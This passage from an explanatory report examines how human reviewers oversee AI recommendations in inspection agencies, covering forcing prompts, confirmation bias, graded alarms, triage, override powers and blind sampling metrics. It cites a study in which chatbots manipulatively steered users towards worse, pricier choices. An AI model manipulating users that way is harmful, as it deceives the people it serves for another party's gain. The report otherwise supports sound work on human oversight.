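People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, so a staff satisfaction survey could lead an agency to drop a design that works. With the forcing designs, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right after a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11% among those who said they enjoyed demanding thought, but only from 3% to 6% among the others. The smaller rise could be chance.

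A later study, however, found no detectable benefit from making people write a response to a warning. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to chatbots that tried to steer them towards particular choices, such as a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. People without help followed 72% of the recommendations, compared with 54% of those who saw a warning at the relevant moment and 63% of those who also had to write a response to it. The 63% figure was not clearly different from either of the others, though groups of about 30 could have missed a modest benefit from writing. These chatbots were manipulative, whereas inspection software that gives bad advice usually does so by mistake.

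*Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies have found cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse. A reviewer who sees the same prompt on every file may also start pasting in the same answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking such questions only at high-stakes moments, for example what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, but they have not tested this.

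A simple warning takes less of the reviewer's time. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, conclude from three experiments in a medical setting that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. This finding does not establish whether a warning still works after a reviewer has seen it every day for a year.

### Checking that makes people more confident in a wrong answer

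Reviewers may also work hard at checking and still end up more convinced of a mistake. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. Two experiments in *Confirmation bias* examined it in people who judged a language model's answers. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right; its actual accuracy was 75%.

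In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave their own guess, talked to the model, and answered again. Before the conversation, half read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each one, they saw the model's written answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of questions from the model that they could look into to check its answer.

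| Experiment | What participants had | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The model to talk to | 69% |
| Conversation | Arguments for both answers, then the model to talk to | 73% |
| Online research | The model's answer | 74% |
| Online research | The model's answer and a list of questions | 73% |
| Online research | No AI | 73% |

No group beat the model's 75% accuracy. Reading both arguments did not clearly improve accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong, with no matching loss on the others. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. People who read both arguments were also worse at judging how likely their answers were to be right.

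The list of questions did not help. In the first wave of the second experiment, people with the list did slightly worse than people without it (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a second wave, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Even with that bonus, online research made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. They may have taken support for one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion.

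The group without AI offers only a rough comparison because it had ten members, whom the researchers recruited separately. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Evidence against the wrong answers was therefore often available online, which makes it more likely that the model's answers influenced how those 106 people searched or interpreted the results.

Participants in both experiments recorded their own estimate before they saw anything from the model. Doing so gave them little protection, probably because they knew so little about the subjects. In the first experiment, their initial guesses were right only 55% of the time. A qualified inspector has a better first opinion to defend, but could be in a similar position with unfamiliar equipment or a new regulation.

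### Explanations that make checking quicker

An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it lets her check a recommendation faster. *AI Watchdog* cites experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier. Explanations that only sound convincing can increase over-reliance. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate how often a language model was right.

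For one of the Lojban questions, for example, the model split a sentence into parts and translated each in turn. Someone who doesn't know Lojban could easily follow this but couldn't tell whether it was true. The list of questions for the same sentence included a suggestion to look up the two words that differed between the possible answers, which a reader could settle with a dictionary in a minute. Other suggestions were vaguer, such as looking for nuances or idioms. Experts thought only about 40% of all the suggested questions were likely to help a beginner, which may be why the lists did so little good.

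Reviewers may not use an explanation even when it exposes the AI's error. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistakes always came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could have spotted the missing one by comparing the list with the photograph. Yet those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately still followed it most of the time when it was wrong.

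A checkable explanation for an AI-drafted inspection report might link each statement to the photograph, measurement or rule behind it. The agency could test whether the links help by planting errors in some drafts and comparing catch rates and review times with and without the links. Links would not reveal what the draft leaves out, so the reviewer would still need an independent list of what the report should contain.

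### Graded alarms

Most alarms give the same signal whether the system is nearly certain or just over its threshold. Graded alarms show how confident the system is, so reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful cases. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Xin Zhou, 2026) compared the two kinds in a simulated subway checkpoint. Students searched baggage images for guns, knives, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30% of the images. The ordinary alarm had two messages, "Danger" and "Safe". The graded one added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images the system was less confident about. Every student used both alarms, with a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

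Zhou measured how well people told dangerous bags from harmless ones by

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations. A system that detects 90% of forbidden items and gives false alarms on 10% of harmless bags has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero.

With two messages, the students scored higher than the system alone, by about 70% with the weakest system, 41% with the middle one and 11% with the best. With four messages and the best system, they scored 1.87, below the 2.56 the system would have scored alone. With the weaker systems, the students' scores did not clearly differ between the two-message and four-message alarms.

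Zhou suggests choosing the alarm to suit the system's reliability, with graded alarms for weaker systems and simple ones for stronger systems. The evidence for using graded alarms with weaker systems is mainly students' stated preferences. The experiment was also very small. Zhou analysed 18 of 21 students, six for each level of reliability, and excluded one of the other three because he was less accurate than the system, which makes people working with the system look better than they were. The experiment is still a useful warning that extra information can make decisions worse. Students may have second-guessed the most reliable system too often when its alarms showed uncertainty, though the experiment did not test why they did worse.

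### Sending people only uncertain or high-stakes cases

An agency could also use the system's confidence to decide which cases a person sees at all. Zhou's settings for the graded alarm show how this might work. Suppose that people see only the images marked "Warning" or "Possible safe":

| System's overall accuracy | Uncertain images per 100 | Errors among the uncertain images | Errors nobody would review |
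|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64 | 24 | 6 |
| 80% | 36 | 13 | 7 |
| 90% | 16 | 6 | 4 |

With the best system, reviewers would see 60% of the errors by reviewing 16% of the images. More than a third of the recommendations they saw would be wrong, so overriding one would be much more likely to help than if they reviewed every image. But these figures come from settings Zhou chose for a simulation. Real systems can make high-confidence errors much more often, and the uncertain images were also harder for people to search.

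Automatic clearance would keep reviewers from seeing the errors the system was confident about. Zhou also tested an arrangement that hid every image the system judged safe. At 90% accuracy, this would hide 3 of every 30 forbidden items, yet the students who used it gave it higher trust ratings than either of the other alarms. Most of the differences in ratings could have been due to chance, and in any case a reviewer's comfort with automatic clearance is not evidence that it is safe.

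The AI's confidence is also a poor guide to how much a mistake would matter. An agency should weigh both the chance of an error and the harm it would cause. A 2% chance of missing a problem in a hospital kitchen that feeds 300 patients may deserve attention before a 10% chance at a café with 30 customers. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, a rule for high-risk uses works only if the organisation can recognise those uses and tell when a change to the system has altered the risk. If the agency's database lists the hospital kitchen as an ordinary caterer, the rule won't send the case to a reviewer.

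Reviewers can choose some of the difficult cases themselves by asking for a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that people who did this followed wrong AI advice less often without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. Making second opinions optional also avoided the extra time people took when they saw one on every case. But this design depends on reviewers knowing when they are unsure, and a reviewer who trusts a wrong recommendation has no reason to ask.

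### Written reasons, workload and authority

Managers can learn what a system misses from inspectors' written reasons for overriding it. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, argues in GovTech's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* that health inspectors should be free to depart from rules that don't fit a situation, provided they record what they did and why. He wrote the article while Boston's contest for a restaurant inspection algorithm was under way, and he does not test the idea. Boston's inspectors later gave reasons for their overrides that did not match the routes they took, so someone has to check written reasons against other records.

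Requiring reasons only for disagreement makes agreement easier, as it was for Polish job-centre clerks. A fairer method is for the software to choose cases at random before anyone decides them and require a short reason for either decision. Requiring reasons for every override and a random sample of approvals would reduce the imbalance but not remove it, because a reviewer who approves would probably not have to write anything. An agency can still require more paperwork for one kind of override if it wants to discourage it, but it should do so deliberately.

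A limit on cases per hour gives reviewers time to check carefully, though it cannot ensure that they use it to check. The Mondaq commentary points out that a reviewer who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day is in a very different position from one with time to disagree, even if both have the same formal powers. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and splitting long duties among several people. A limit means more staff, longer queues or fewer reviews. An agency could set the limit by timing reviewers who find most planted errors, then try different limits in randomly chosen teams.

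The power to stop a process is different from the power to override one recommendation. When Allegheny's tool calculated scores from faulty data, each override affected only one call. If a screener had noticed the pattern, the useful response would have been to suspend the tool until somebody checked its data. The Mondaq commentary lists several powers for reviewers, including stopping the process, asking for more information and escalating the matter. It also distinguishes approval before an action from review afterwards, which can at best limit the damage. A reviewer will rarely use these powers if managers blame her for the delay, or if she benefits when the AI's output goes through. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers have no stake in approval. The agency also needs a plan for working while the system is off.

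Practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills reviewers need. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular unaided work or rotation between aided and unaided versions of the same task. The colonoscopy studies don't establish how quickly skills fade, so the right amount of practice is unknown. Unaided cases take longer if the AI saves time, but they also show how well people perform without it, which an agency needs to know to judge whether the AI helps. The agency can get both the practice and this measurement from reviews it should do anyway by hiding the AI's result on a random sample of cases.

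### An agency with 1,000 reports a week

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 inspection reports a week. An AI system flags 100 for possible violations and clears the other 900. The staff has 100 hours a week for review, and a full review takes 40 minutes. They can glance at every report for six minutes, or they can fully review the 100 flagged reports and 50 drawn at random from those the AI cleared.

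Suppose also that 60 of the flagged reports contain a real violation, as do 18 (2%) of the cleared ones. For simplicity, assume that a full review is always right. A reviewer who only glances at the reports wrongly dismisses 15% of the real violations in the flagged reports, notices 10% of those in the cleared reports, cancels half of the false flags and raises needless queries about 2% of the sound reports. These rates are invented for illustration.

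| Average result per week | Glance at all 1,000 | Full review of 100 flagged and 50 cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations found among flagged reports | 51 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Hidden violations found among cleared reports | about 2 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Total violations found | about 53 of 78 | 61 of 78 |
| False flags left standing | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Needless queries about cleared reports | about 18 | 0 |

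The random sample finds fewer hidden violations than the glance because it covers only one cleared report in 18. Full review still finds more violations overall because it wrongly dismisses fewer of the real ones in flagged reports. Under these assumptions, a glance would have to notice more than 56% of the hidden violations to find as many in total, or 22% if it wrongly dismissed only 5% of the real violations in flagged reports instead of 15%. Glancing at every report could be the better choice where violations are obvious, as a missing signature might be.

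The main purpose of the random sample is to measure what the AI misses. If each cleared report has a 2% chance of hiding a violation, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 reports. If an agency found none in its first week, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%, or more than 50 hidden violations a week. For 200 reports, which take four weeks, the chance of finding none at a 2% rate falls to about 2%. Finding none in 200 would suggest a rate below about 1.5%.

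These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of finding none rises to about 45% for 50 reports and 4% for 200. Four weeks of results can be combined only if the system and the reports stay much the same, so the agency should start counting again after a major update.

The reviews should also be blind. If reviewers know that the AI cleared a report, they may read it less carefully, as study participants did with unmarked images. The agency can mix the 50 cleared reports with the 100 flagged ones and hide the AI's results until the reviewer has recorded her own decision, which she can change after seeing the AI's result. The software has to choose the 50, because a reviewer may choose short or familiar files. An agency worried about particular premises can sample more of their reports and adjust its estimate accordingly.

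Desk review can't reveal what the inspector failed to record, so the agency has to send a second inspector to a few of the premises to measure that kind of error.

### What to record

For every case in the blind sample, the agency should save the reviewer's first judgement, the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the time taken. It also needs a correct answer from someone who has seen neither of the first two, or from a planted error. With these records it can calculate four measures:

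| Measure | Calculation | What it can hide if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Error-catch rate (c) | Wrong recommendations reversed ÷ all wrong recommendations | A reviewer who reverses everything scores 100% |
| False-reversal rate (w) | Correct recommendations reversed ÷ all correct recommendations | A rubber stamp scores a perfect 0% |
| Override accuracy | Correct overrides ÷ all overrides | A reviewer who makes one safe override and approves everything else scores 100% |
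| Review time | Minutes per case, by type and length of case | A file may be open without anyone reading it |

Override accuracy is the easiest of the first three to measure, because the agency only has to check the cases that reviewers reversed. It also gives a simpler form of the break-even condition. For yes-or-no decisions, with *e* again standing for the share of wrong recommendations,

override accuracy = e·c / (e·c + (1 − e)·w)

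When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, review improves decisions only if override accuracy is above 50%. This measure would easily distinguish the two reviewers who each overrode 5% of 20,000 recommendations. About 5% of overrides were correct for the reviewer who made decisions worse, compared with about 90% for the one who improved them.

The threshold changes when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a missed danger does as much harm as 20 needless actions, overrides that add an inspection are worthwhile if at least 1 in 21 is correct, or about 5%. Overrides that cancel an alarm are worthwhile only if at least 20 in 21 are correct, or about 95%. An agency should therefore calculate override accuracy separately for each direction. It still needs the error-catch rate, because override accuracy doesn't count the wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted.

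Review time is useful mainly as a warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when cases become more complex. Either pattern can mean that attention is fading, but a reviewer may also have become faster with practice, so the agency should first check what share of errors the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge individual performance. Reporting times by team would reduce that risk. A minimum time per file would make the figures less informative, because staff could meet it by leaving each file open while they did something else.
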